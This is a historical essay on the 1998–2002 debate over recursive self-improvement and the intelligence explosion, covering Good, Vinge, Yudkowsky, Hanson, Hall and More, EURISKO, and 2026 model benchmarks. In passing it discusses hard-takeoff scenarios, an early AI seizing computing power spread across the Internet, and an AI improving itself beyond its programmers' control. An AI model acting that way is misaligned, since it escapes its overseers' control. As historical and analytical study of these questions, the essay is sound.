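# Recursive self-improvement in the 2000s debate: the argument from a human-level learner to an intelligence explosion, and the objections to it

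## The argument and where it was debated

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system's improvements to itself make it better at finding further improvements. In artificial intelligence (AI), the idea is that a program able to write good software could work on its own code, become more intelligent, and then find changes it could not have found before. Around 2000, a few writers argued that this would take a machine from roughly human ability to far above it, possibly very quickly. They made their case in web essays and on e-mail lists, and their critics mostly replied in the same places.

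The basic idea predates the 2000s. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

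Good's argument begins with a machine that is, by definition, already a better engineer than any human, so he needed a separate reason to think that whoever could build a human-level machine could build an ultraintelligent one. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that a machine with a man's intelligence was pointless, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. In reply, Good wrote that he thought it "fairly probable", though he offered no calculation, that an ultraintelligent machine could be built for double the cost of a human-level one.

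Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, gave the idea its best-known form. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, it will be much faster and will include the creation of still more intelligent entities, even more quickly. He called this point a singularity because existing models of the future stop working there, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He kept to those dates in *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010).

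Like Good, Vinge did not explain how a machine would get from human-level intelligence to something greater. He wrote that if people can make a machine the equal of a human, there is little doubt that they can make a more intelligent one shortly afterwards. In the next decade, writers on mailing lists tried to explain how this would happen.

### The argument in four steps

Put in order, their argument runs like this:

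1. A program learns as well as a person. It is a human-level learner, meaning that it can acquire any skill or body of knowledge about as well as a person can.
2. It acquires broad knowledge at machine speed.
3. It applies that knowledge, which now includes programming and AI research, to its own code.
4. Each gain in intelligence makes the next one easier to find.

Step 1 is a premise, and the dispute covered here is about what follows if somebody does build such a program. Vinge also mentions the arguments of Roger Penrose and John Searle that machines cannot think at all.

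The objection to step 2 is that fast reading is only part of learning. Some knowledge comes from practice and experiment, which can go only as fast as events in the world allow. Good had already seen that storage would not be the obstacle. He estimated that a person can learn at most ten million statements in a lifetime, which a machine of the 1960s could store without much difficulty. He thought recall was the nearly magical part of human memory.

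Step 3 faces a different objection, that a mind may know a lot about programming and still not know how to make itself more intelligent. Humans have human-level intelligence but cannot yet make their own brains more intelligent.

Most of the dispute is over step 4. J. Storrs Hall, who wrote on nanotechnology and AI, pointed out that if humans can, given enough time, build an AI that is their equal, then that AI can also build its own equal, but it does not follow that either can improve itself without limit. That depends on the returns to self-improvement, meaning how much further improvement a given gain in intelligence makes possible relative to how much harder the next gain has become. The economist Robin Hanson held that later gains get harder, and he and the philosopher Max More expected the economy and its institutions to determine how fast improvement happens. Participants in a 2001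 thread discussed the related question of whether an early AI could take over computing power scattered across the Internet.

An example from Yudkowsky (2001), *Re: What is the singularity?*, illustrates the arithmetic behind step 4. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years while humans do the research. AIs then take over, running on the computers they are improving, and each doubling still takes two years of the AIs' own time. Each doubling halves that time on an outside clock, so the intervals are two years, one year, six months, three months and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds four years, so in this calculation the speed is infinite by then. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most prolific advocate of the argument, recalled that he and others had speculated about this "half-seriously".

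The caution was justified, because the total time stays finite only if every part of the work speeds up together. If each round also needs one month in a chip factory that runs at its old pace, twelve rounds take at least a year and a hundred take more than eight years, so speed no longer becomes infinite in a finite time. Speed would still double nearly every month, but the factory would be a bottleneck, a step that limits the whole process however much the rest improves.

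Yudkowsky's own plan did not take the four steps strictly in sequence. He wanted to build a seed AI, which Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, described as "initially dumber than human" but able to redesign itself, and then to redesign itself again with the intelligence it had gained. His notice *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* defined a seed AI as one designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. A seed AI would therefore start step 3 well before it finished step 1, so his version depends less on anyone building a human-level learner by hand and more on an AI being able to improve itself while it is still a mediocre programmer.

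### Singularity, explosion and takeoff

Participants in the debate knew that the word "singularity" caused confusion. In the same message, which reposts a letter published in *Dr. Dobb's Journal* in March 2000, Yudkowsky traced how its meaning had drifted. Vinge had taken the word from the centre of a black hole, where the known laws of physics break down, and applied it to a writer's difficulty in predicting beings more intelligent than the writer. Other people then tried to work out a date. The most famous attempt matched Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip, to an estimate of the brain's processing power, and arrived at 2035. Others collected any graph that went to infinity. World population was a favourite because a hyperbola fitted to it reaches infinity in 2029, though that has nothing to do with machine intelligence.

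The intelligence explosion is a narrower claim than any of these, because it is about one mechanism, better minds making better minds. It could be true even if Moore's law stopped tomorrow or the results were quite predictable, and it could be false even if technology changed very rapidly. Evidence about chips or economic growth therefore bears on it only indirectly.

People on the lists used the word "takeoff" when discussing how fast the explosion would go. A hard takeoff is a rise from roughly human to far superhuman intelligence within hours to months, and a soft takeoff is the same rise over years to decades. Both terms were in use by September 1998, when Vinge told the Extropians list that he thought a very hard takeoff was the most likely outcome. He thought the second most likely was no singularity at all, because people would never learn to manage the complexity of large software.

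Some versions of the argument described an even faster takeoff. In an April 2002 exchange, one list member described the hardest takeoff he knew of, in which an AI writes all the remaining software by itself in the last few minutes. He attributed the scenario to Yudkowsky and others. In *Re: singularity logic loop*, Yudkowsky (2002) objected to the description of what the AI would do to humanity afterwards, but did not dispute the timescale.

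Some of his reasons for expecting speed did not depend on self-improvement. Yudkowsky (2001) pointed out in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* that an AI could add hardware, and that transistors switch much faster than neurons fire. These reasons are separate from step 4, because a human-level program running a thousand times faster than a person would change a great deal even if it never improved its own design.

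### The lists and the people

The Extropians were techno-optimists, mostly libertarian, who wanted to use technology to overcome ageing, stupidity and other human limits. Max More, who was president of their organisation, the Extropy Institute, wrote in *Extropy Institute information* (1997) that their e-mail list began in 1991. *A double feature on the extropians*, a recent retrospective, lists the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and the philosopher Nick Bostrom among the prominent members, along with three men whom many suspect of having invented Bitcoin. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* contains about 256,000 messages from twenty years.

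Hanson thought the main trouble with discussions of the singularity was that people never stayed on one claim long enough to test it. For the symposium that became *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson 1998), he invited 34 people to comment specifically on Vinge's idea. Those invited included Good, Minsky, the physicist Freeman Dyson and Yudkowsky. Thirteen people sent comments, and Vinge replied to them. A discussion open to anyone followed on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September 1998.

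The experiment produced serious written objections, several of which nobody has improved on much since. But on 16 September Hanson gave up on his original aim. He told the list he had assumed that Vinge had a definite analysis to defend, and had found only the claim that big changes will come when there are superhumans. Yudkowsky was offering a more definite analysis, which Hanson had been putting off answering to keep the discussion on Vinge.

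Yudkowsky turned nineteen during those two weeks. Earlier that year he had published a first version of *Coding a Transhuman AI*, his design for a self-improving program. He also had complaints about the Extropians list. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) reported that its members found too little about what to do now, too many poor posts, and nobody with the resources to act. He started a restricted list for practical projects, then started a second list, SL4, in February 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of his scale for how strange a future a person can contemplate calmly.

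In July 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with Brian and Sabine Atkins. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives its original purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. *The Plan to Singularity* had set 2010 as the target date, with 2005 preferable.

Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described SL4 as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, one that preferred advanced topics to going over the basics again. This kept the standard of discussion high, but it also makes agreement on SL4 about the four steps weak evidence for them, since a sceptic who wanted to reopen step 1 or step 3 was likely to be off topic. Basic criticism had more room on the Extropians list and in Hanson's symposium.

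Ben Goertzel and James Rogers also appear often in the debate. Goertzel was chief technology officer of Webmind, a company trying to build and sell a general AI, so he already had working code and employees when he came to the subject. Rogers was a software engineer who wrote to the lists about algorithms and hardware. Both took machine intelligence seriously, and their disagreements with Yudkowsky are often more useful than those of people who thought the subject silly.

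This account of an early-2000s debate starts in 1998 because the symposium and the first version of *Coding a Transhuman AI* both date from that year, and much of the argument on SL4 from 2000 to 2002 replied to one or elaborated on the other. Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the same disagreement at length in 2008, in blog posts later collected as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013).

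### The computers they had in mind

Everyone in the debate had lived through decades of Moore's law, and it shaped what they found plausible. In March 2000 the *Washington Post* reported that Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, believed a forecast that computers would be a million times more powerful by 2030. The forecast only extrapolated Moore's law, since a millionfold increase in thirty years is about twenty doublings, or one every eighteen months. SL4 members shared the article, and Greg A (2000), in *Re: washington post article*, replied with a pitch for his own company's automation software.

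Nobody knew how much of this power a mind would need. Vinge reports that most people at a workshop held by the supercomputer firm Thinking Machines in August 1992 thought hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest machines of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, which could leave the hardware short by a factor of ten billion. These two estimates differ by a factor of ten million and could support almost any date, so the period's forecasts deserve less weight than its reasoning about what happens afterwards.

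Around 2000, there were two cheap ways to get a lot of computing power. One was the cluster, a roomful of ordinary PCs joined by a fast local network and working as a single machine. The other was volunteer computing. SETI@home, which the University of California, Berkeley, launched in 1999, sent pieces of radio-telescope data to volunteers' home computers, which searched them for alien signals when otherwise idle. Millions of people eventually signed up. The project suited the Internet because each computer could work on its piece alone for hours. It was far from obvious that the work of running a mind could be divided in the same way.

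Yudkowsky once planned to run his finished program across the Internet. He dropped the idea, and the main reason he gave in *The Plan to Singularity* was that such a public project would invite regulation and protest. The alternative was to rent a supercomputer.

By September 2000, eight months after publishing that essay, Yudkowsky had marked much of it obsolete because he now thought a small private team might build a seed AI with fewer resources. On his personal website, he later called everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". On the same page, he still describes an AI that rewrites itself, grows more intelligent and rapidly reaches superintelligence, and he credits Good with the name "intelligence explosion". He thus withdrew his early designs and timetables but kept the idea of an intelligence explosion. His essays from 1998 to 2002 record how he argued for it between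 the ages of eighteen and twenty-three.

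## From human-level learning to broad knowledge

The second step of the argument is that a program that learns as well as a person would soon know a great deal without anyone entering the knowledge by hand. The idea goes back to Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence, which Hall (2007) uses to open the analysis in *Self-improving AI*. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he estimated that sixty people working at that rate might program an adult mind in fifty years if they never threw anything away. He wanted a quicker method, so he proposed programming an imitation of a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with many blank pages and so little mechanism that it would be easy to program.

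Hall assumed that raising the machine would take part of one adult's time for twenty years, which is less than 1% of Turing's three thousand person-years. He also pointed out that adults can still learn, draw inferences and form new concepts, so anyone who programs an adult mind directly has to program these abilities anyway. Programmers might as well write these abilities first and let the machine learn the rest.

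### Gingell and Fabulich on learning from scratch

Matt Gingell made much the same proposal on the Extropians list on 19 May 2000. He was replying to Yudkowsky (2000), who had announced a new version of his design for a seed AI the day before, in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*. Gingell said the design demanded too much of its first program. He would start with a "burbling infant". Its programmers would connect a powerful learning system to raw pixels and let it form its own idea of a physical object, rather than write a data structure for one. They would also let it find out which control moved which limb. Gingell's hypothesis was that a machine could in principle acquire all the skills and knowledge it needed by learning. He thought that building such a machine would solve general intelligence and make self-improvement of source code "a historical footnote".

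Dan Fabulich defended Yudkowsky's design. He replied that Gingell's method works if you have millions of years and plenty of trials, or instant feedback on how good each candidate learner is. Gingell answered that learning is not blind search. A child learns not to touch a hot stove after doing it once or twice, without spending years trying thousands of random strategies.

Fabulich replied that a child learns quickly because evolution has already done the slow part of the learning. Babies a few months old show surprise when an object vanishes or starts to move without a push. He thought they had not had time to learn this, so the knowledge must come from their genes, and a machine without it would need time on an evolutionary scale to catch up. Gingell agreed that babies inherit something, but he bet that it was a general ability to extract patterns rather than a large set of rules. He estimated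 the brain's power at ten trillion operations a second, and was confident that on a machine that powerful he could extract a working theory of objects from raw sense data in a few months.

Fabulich thought no amount of computing power would give a program broad knowledge. The program could list many ways of dividing up what it sees, but it would have no way to rank them. He compared this to looking for the highest point in a landscape without knowing the height of any point. Our ancestors had a way to rank them, because they acted on their ideas and either reproduced or did not.

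This was a good objection, and Gingell had a precise answer to it. A learner can prefer the theory that gives the shortest description of its data. This is Occam's razor in a technical form called minimum description length, where the quantity to minimise is

L(theory) + L(data, given the theory).

Gingell's example was a set of strings such as ab, aab and aaabbb. One theory is that the set contains any string of a's and b's. Another is that it contains only strings of one or more a's followed by one or more b's, and a third is that it contains just the examples seen so far. If the strings are all sixteen letters long, each takes sixteen bits under the first theory, one per letter. Under the second, each string is specified by where the a's stop, and choosing among the fifteen possible places takes just under four bits. Over several strings, saving about twelve bits on each outweighs the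 extra length of the rule, which is only slightly longer. The third theory saves nothing, because stating it means writing out all the examples.

The program can do this calculation without feedback from the outside world. According to Gingell, a program that compressed a large amount of text this way would save space by grouping common strings into words, and then save more by finding a grammar.

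Today's language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn in a closely related way. A model assigns each possible next word a probability p, and an ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for that word, so a model that predicts text better can also compress it better. Its programmers do not supply a grammar or a list of objects. Prediction provides the ranking that Fabulich thought was missing, and Gingell was right on this central point.

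Neither Fabulich nor Gingell defended a completely blank slate. Fabulich argued that people have Occam's razor only because evolution gave it to them, and Gingell was happy to build it in. In his last message, Fabulich held that human problem-solving is a collection of "hacks, kludges and all" that programmers would have to enter by hand. That prediction has held up poorly, but his expectation that a learner without human instincts would need a huge amount of experience has held up much better.

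Two years later, Peter Voss (2002), who was building a prototype general AI, defined general intelligence in *Essentials of general intelligence* as "the ability to learn anything" in principle. Because this definition depends on learning rather than stored knowledge, he expected most of the effort spent on loading machines with facts, of which the Cyc project was the best-known example, to be wasted. He admitted that generality can weaken performance on a specific task, and that IBM's Deep Blue would not have become chess champion if its designers had also made it learn language and direct air traffic. His learner would have to choose its own data, act on its surroundings and keep learning as it operated.

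### Whether learning ability has a ceiling

Even a very good learner might reach a limit on what it can learn. Hall asked whether there is a level of ability at which a program can improve itself without limit. He called this universality, by analogy with computers. Any computer above a fairly modest threshold can run any program that another computer can, given enough time and memory.

Animals suggest that there is no such level. Crows, parrots and chimpanzees all learn, but each species has a clear limit, and a chimpanzee will never build a chimpanzee-level AI. People could also have a limit, though a higher one. They learn quickly in childhood, in fixed phases, and then settle into a stable understanding of the world. Hall also considered an argument from inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some patterns over others. A strong bias makes learning fast but confines it to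 the areas that the bias suits, so any learner fast enough to be useful would be narrow. The history of AI seemed to support this, since the programs that tried to improve themselves, including EURISKO, had all stopped making progress.

Hall first replied that humans are too different from other animals for the difference to be only one of degree. Humans and chimpanzees have almost the same genes, but only about 100,000 chimpanzees remain, roughly the number of humans born every eight hours. Neanderthals had larger brains than modern humans, but their technology barely changed for a hundred thousand years. He thought the best explanation was that humans have a single general learning ability that chimpanzees and Neanderthals lacked.

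He found a second reply more convincing. An individual scientist may have the wrong bias and stay stuck, but a scientific community contains people with many different biases, one of which eventually fits the problem. Science as a whole shows no sign of an upper limit. Anyone who can build a machine as intelligent as a person can also build one that emulates a scientific community, so he concluded that universality is possible.

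This reply makes a rapid takeoff less likely because it attributes unlimited learning to a community rather than a single mind. Hall accepted this, and suggested that the average person may fall just below universality and that unlimited self-improvement would need a community of AIs, each at the level of a research scientist. The evidence from science is also weaker than he implied. Science has gone a few centuries without a visible limit, but it could still reach one much later, and scientists learn from instruments and experiments as well as from one another.

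But step 2 requires only a machine that can learn what people already know, not a universal learner. Human-level learners can collectively learn all of that, since people already have.

### What speed adds

Hall expected a human-level program to run 1,000 times as fast as a person after ten years of progress in hardware, on a machine of the same price. He then listed what it could do. Multiplying each of his times by 1,000 gives the human working time that it stands for:

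| Task | Hall's time for the machine | The same in human time |
|---|---|---|
| Read an average book | 1 second | 17 minutes |
| Take a college course | 10 minutes | 167 hours |
| Write a book, with research | 2 to 3 hours | 2,000 to 3,000 hours |
| Produce a lifetime's intellectual output | about 2 weeks | 38 years |

The last three are reasonable, but the first is not. An average book takes a person about six hours to read, so reading it in one second would require a speed-up of about 20,000. The factor of 1,000 is also generous, because it requires computing power to double every year for ten years. Over the same decade, doubling every eighteen months gives a factor of about 100, and doubling every two years gives 32.

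In *What about the Singularity?*, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2006) used a much larger number. He imagined that his laboratory finishes a human-level AI at noon on a Friday and everyone goes off to celebrate, leaving the computers running. He estimated that electronics is six to eight orders of magnitude faster than the brain, and used the low end to assume that the AI thinks a million times as fast as a person. When his colleagues return 72 hours later, the AI has had the equivalent of 72 million hours to itself, or more than 8,200 years.

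Kuipers thought the human-level learner would most likely have gone insane from boredom, so he did not worry much. But if it found ways to educate itself, perhaps with a community of similar minds for company, he could not imagine any limit to what it might do by Monday.

The boredom matters for learning. A mind that reads 250 words a minute without a break would get through about a trillion words in 8,200 years, so it would need an enormous library. Anything that depends on the outside world would also seem extremely slow to it. If a person took one minute to answer its question, it would wait almost two years by its own clock.

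Speed also does not give a mind abilities it lacks. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running fast, from "strong superhumanity", which exceeds a human mind in more than speed. He asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at very high speed, would add up to any human insight. In his reply to Vinge, More observed that a very fast dog still cannot play chess or solve differential equations. He also doubted that a few fast human-level minds would change much, since people can already divide a large problem among many researchers.

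The dog example is a better argument against step 4 than against step 2. A dog cannot learn calculus at any speed, but a human-level learner can, by definition, and extra speed lets it learn calculus and everything else in the library sooner. Hall and Vinge disagreed about whether a fast human mind would have a similar limit. Hall thought that if human intelligence is universal, machines would differ from people only in quantity.

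Current models provide a rough test of what extra thinking time can do. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 short questions that people find easy, in groups of four close variants, and chose them because at least one AI model had got them wrong. They varied how long each model reasoned before it answered. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high effort, its score for consistently correct answers rose from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 67% to 70% on questions about images. More thinking helped much more when the model already had the necessary information in usable form than when it had misread the picture.

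### What there is to learn from

During the May 2000 exchange, Martin Ling, another list member, suggested that a program could get its millions of trials in a simulated environment, which can run much faster than the real world. He thought the main difficulty would be setting the criteria for success.

About ten years later, the computer scientist Nick Szabo argued that the difficulty was the simulations. He had worked with evolutionary algorithms, which generate many candidate designs, test them and vary the best. Such a program can learn about the real world only to the extent that its simulation is accurate. Engineers can simulate electronic circuits well, and the method had produced useful ones, but most of the world is much harder to simulate. He therefore expected steady gains, larger in some fields than in others, and no runaway improvement. He also thought that a large store of human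 writing, such as Wikipedia, was almost meaningless to a computer.

He was wrong about the writing. Language models acquired very broad knowledge from it without simulating the world, because people had already observed the world and written down the results. His point about accurate feedback holds up better. Kelly and colleagues open with the best recent results of AI, all in fields where a computer can check an answer exactly. These results include gold-medal performance at a world programming contest, machine-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and a reported formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in the proof-checking language Lean.

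Learning from text also takes far more words than a person ever encounters. Children hear at most about 30 to 40 million words by the age of three, according to *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026), while developers routinely train even freely available models on trillions. One trillion words is at least 25,000 times the child's total. The gap is smaller between older children and small models. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) follows a small model through training on the equivalent of 230 billion words, about 2,300 times the roughly 100 million that a child has encountered by thirteen.

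These ratios are rough. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) puts a college-aged person's total at about 350 million words, with the caveat that people hear language in a rich setting while models get only the text. For example, a toddler who hears the word "cup" can usually see the cup. Models do learn something from small amounts of text. *Baby Scale* (2026) reports that models trained on transcripts of what individual children heard do acceptably on grammar, but less well on meaning and knowledge of the world.

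To compare how learning speeds up, Frank also fitted a statistical model to the vocabularies of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months. In the model, the odds that a child says a given word grow as age raised to a power κ. If κ is 1, every hour of hearing speech counts the same, and the odds double when the child's age doubles. The children's κ was between about 10.6 and 13.3. With a κ of 11, doubling a child's age multiplies the odds by about 2,000, so older children get much more out of each word they hear.

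For comparison, Frank trained versions of GPT-2, an early language model, on up to 24 million words of speech to children. Their κ stayed close to 1.

The argument's proponents assumed a learner that gets better at learning, and the children fit that description much better than the models. But the children's acceleration may come partly from their growing brains and partly from using the language they already know to work out the rest. Frank's result also concerns small models of an old design during their initial training, so it does not rule out acceleration in larger ones. He notes that models can learn to pick up new things from examples in their input, but that this ability typically appears only after training on far more data than a child receives.

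### How current models differ from the learner of 2000

Gingell expected an infant that would start with pixels and limbs and learn language later. Developers got broad knowledge by starting with text, and the resulting models are still weakest at the skills his infant would have learned first. In tests by Kelly and colleagues, 73% of the models' wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging which way an arrow points. People did best on the visual questions and worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right.

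The models' knowledge is more uneven than poor. The top five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, while people with pen and paper got about 91% of a comparable set. But when a model had to answer all four variants in a group correctly, four times each, the top five averaged only 85.8%. Nobody asked the people to repeat their answers, so there is no comparable human figure. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model relied too much on the large amount of text it knew, either solving the well-known version of a puzzle and missing a changed detail or accepting a false premise.

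Voss also criticised AI systems that do all their learning in one batch and cannot adjust afterwards without retraining. Most language models still get their general knowledge this way. After training, a model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, normally stay fixed while people use it. The model can learn from what it reads during a session, but it starts the next one with the same parameters unless the developer has retrained it. Software can save notes for the model to read later, which helps, but a person retains more than notes from practising a skill.

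Models have very quickly become better at learning within a session. The ARC Prize Foundation designed *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) to measure how efficiently a player learns something new. It consists of unfamiliar turn-based games that use no language and require little prior knowledge. Players get no rules and no stated goal, and one skill they need, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, is carrying lessons from one level to the next. At the launch in March 2026, humans scored 100% and the best AI scored 0.26% (ARC Prize, 2026). By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on levels that it completed, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That comparison leaves out the levels it failed, and Astra had already read far more than any human player. Still, the result shows a model learning an unfamiliar task from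 about as little experience as a person needs, which is much closer to what Gingell and Voss had in mind than absorbing trillions of words.

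## From broad knowledge to rewriting its own code

A program that can learn what people know can learn to program, and it can read everything that AI researchers have published about programs like itself. In step 3 of the argument, it applies this knowledge to its own code. The third part of Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) gives the most detailed account of how it might do so. It assumes general intelligence and describes what could happen next.

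### How skill would wrap around

Yudkowsky described a mind in layers. Basic subsystems, such as the code for memory, produce general talents, which combine with experience to produce competence in particular fields, such as programming. An excellent human programmer cannot rewrite how their own memory works, but an AI could. Its competence at programming would "wrap around" and improve its basic subsystems, which would improve its talents and, in turn, its programming.

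Suppose an AI rewrites its memory search so that it more often recalls similar bugs from the past. It is now a slightly better programmer and may notice a further improvement to the memory search that it missed the first time, or it may notice nothing. Yudkowsky expected these second-round effects to be small as long as the AI had written only a few minor parts of itself.

He called a process weakly self-improving if whatever does the improving stays the same. Human culture is an example. Each discovery makes the next one easier, but the brains that make them have hardly changed in fifty thousand years. In strong self-improvement, the gains also make the improver more intelligent. He knew of no example of this in nature, and concluded that we cannot use the growth of human culture to predict how slowly such a process would start or how fast it would later go. That is reasonable, but it also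 means that his own expectations have no historical precedent.

Yudkowsky called self-improvement "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI". In February 2002 he guessed that 80% of the effort of building a seed AI would go into general intelligence, 10% into self-improvement and 10% into making it friendly. His *Milestones for GISAI* (2001) set modest first goals. The AI's parts had to work separately, and then together to produce a single "choreographed" thought, with the programmers arranging every step in advance.

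### From compiler to co-author

An optimizing compiler is a program that translates other programs into a form that runs faster, without changing what they do. Yudkowsky took it as the starting point for several scales of progress. Three of them have four stages each:

| Stage | What the AI can do with code | How far its improvements lead | Who drives development |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speed up code without changing the algorithm | It applies fixed routines until they find nothing more | The programmers, who gain no more from the AI than from a compiler |
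| 2 | Swap one algorithm for another that serves the same simple purpose | It searches for changes, at an exponentially rising cost for steady gains | The programmers, while the AI improves a handful of parts |
| 3 | Invent and test new algorithms against simple measures of usefulness | It always has many small improvements in view, but only the programmers open up new kinds | The programmers' creativity, although the AI does a significant share of the work |
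| 4 | Invent a process that adds to its intelligence and fit it into the whole system | Some improvements make it intelligent enough to see new kinds of improvement | Both, with the same kind of work, though the programmers are better at it or have more time |

An AI could be further along on one scale than on another. At stage 2 in the first column, it would understand, for example, what two programs have in common if both keep a stack of items but store them differently. At stage 3, it could invent an algorithm, though not necessarily a good one. Yudkowsky expected a young AI to work on small parts of itself, using clear performance measures from its programmers.

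He stopped at stage 4 because AI researchers regarded talk of anything beyond it as taboo. In the next stages, presumably, the AI would contribute as much as the programmers and then more. At some point it could keep improving without them, if each round of changes enabled it to find the next.

He expected an AI to get that far mainly because people would already have solved the problem. If programmers can write an AI and improve it until it is as intelligent as they are, then human-level intelligence is enough to improve its code, and he thought it "biological chauvinism" to say that the AI could never master the task. This is a good argument that the task is possible in principle, but a weaker one that a single machine could do it, because the work might take a whole community of researchers, as Hall suggested. The AI could run copies of itself, but each copy would need its own computing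 power.

Yudkowsky also thought that an AI could be useful before it reached human level. Compilers already produce better low-level code than most people would, because they process every line more thoroughly than any programmer would. An AI of modest intelligence might do the same at higher levels of design.

### A sense for code

People can see at once that a chair lying on its side is still a chair, because a large part of the brain processes vision. They have nothing similar for code, so a programmer has to work out whether two long listings do the same job. Yudkowsky compared human programmers to blind painters who put down one pixel at a time, and thought this explained why software breaks so easily.

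Yudkowsky proposed giving the AI a "codic" modality, a set of subsystems that would do for code what the visual cortex does for images. In an earlier version of the idea, from his *Singularity Analysis* (1998), the AI would perceive instructions directly as it wrote them and again as they ran, so mistakes would stand out. With such a sense, the AI might become a better programmer than any human while its general intelligence was still below human level.

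Yudkowsky was right that a machine's programming could run ahead of its other abilities. Language models became very good at programming while they still miscounted objects in simple pictures. But he was wrong about where the ability would come from. Models acquired it by training on an enormous amount of code that people had written, without anyone having to design a codic modality.

The codic sense was one of about a dozen advantages that he claimed for machine minds. Some were about speed and hardware. The part of the brain that handles planning grew sixfold, relative to other primates, over five million years of human evolution, and he calculated that Moore's law would increase computing power by the same factor in 3.9 years. He also claimed that AIs could pass memories and skills to one another directly, without putting them into words, and could inspect their own processes for forming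 memories or directing attention, which people cannot do. An AI could also combine careful thought with brute calculation, as if the chess champion Garry Kasparov could wonder about a move and have Deep Blue's analysis of a million positions appear in his intuition a moment later.

He also listed human advantages. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, which gave it far more raw computing power than any supercomputer of 2002, and evolution had refined its low-level design much more than a programming team could. The machine advantages also depend on a suitable design. For example, a program can copy its memories to another program only if both store them in the same way.

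### Max More's objection

In Hanson's 1998 symposium, Max More made the most direct objection to step 3. He had no doubt that somebody would eventually build a human-level AI. But he argued that cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not managed to use it to raise human intelligence, and he saw no reason why AIs should do better. Like people, a human-level AI would have a limited imagination and a limited ability to follow long chains of reasoning, and extra speed would not give it the fundamentally better ideas about intelligence that it needed.

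Max More accepted that once superintelligence existed, the next step should be easier. But he doubted that the first step would be quick, and thought large improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised, and said that trying to answer it led him to write *Coding a Transhuman AI*. He answered that genes and development wire the human brain, and neither improves when a cognitive scientist comes up with an excellent new theory of memory. The scientist cannot install the theory in their own head, whereas an AI could read its source code, change it and run the result. Cognitive scientists' failure to improve their own minds is therefore little evidence about what an AI could do.

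In 2002 Yudkowsky added a reason to think that a mind that could edit its own design would find plenty to improve. Evolution almost never makes two changes that are useful together but harmful separately, whereas engineers do so routinely. Brains should therefore have very good small parts but poor overall organisation. This is plausible for brains, but an AI designed by people would not have the same faults.

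In his reply, he also made some large concessions. He did not know whether he could reach superintelligence if he suddenly gained the ability to reprogram his neurons, and he expected that he would cripple himself by accident first. He admitted that if one had to guess where AIs would get stuck, the level at which all humans have got stuck was a fair choice.

Both men were partly right. Developers today can read and change any of a language model's parameters, but they usually cannot tell from reading them which changes would make the model more intelligent. Access is therefore much less useful without understanding, which supports More. But AI researchers have still made their systems far more capable by using better training methods, more data and more computing power, and an AI as good as those researchers could do the same work. More's comparison with cognitive scientists was therefore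 a poor one, because the AI would be doing AI research.

### EURISKO, a program that edited its own rules

A program that could read and change its own code existed before this debate began. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, had the idea for it in 1976 and described the results in *EURISKO* (1983). The program was a successor to AM, his program for discovering mathematics. AM started from elementary set theory and used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to invent concepts and judge whether they were interesting. It reached arithmetic and prime numbers, then stopped producing good concepts because its heuristics did not suit the new fields it had opened up and it could not create new heuristics.

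Lenat's solution was to store heuristics in the same format as every other concept. One of EURISKO's rules was to generalize any operation that had often succeeded. Since heuristics were operations too, the program could apply this rule to another heuristic, or even to the rule itself.

EURISKO's best-known success was at Traveller, a wargame in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. The program ran simulated battles for 1,300 hours of computing time and turned the results into design rules. Most human players entered about twenty huge ships. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. After the first exchange of fire in a typical battle, the enemy had 15 ships left and EURISKO had 81. EURISKO won the national tournament in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organisers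 had changed the rules.

Lenat went through EURISKO's results about every twelve hours of running time, deleting rules he thought were bad and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%, and wrote that neither could have won alone.

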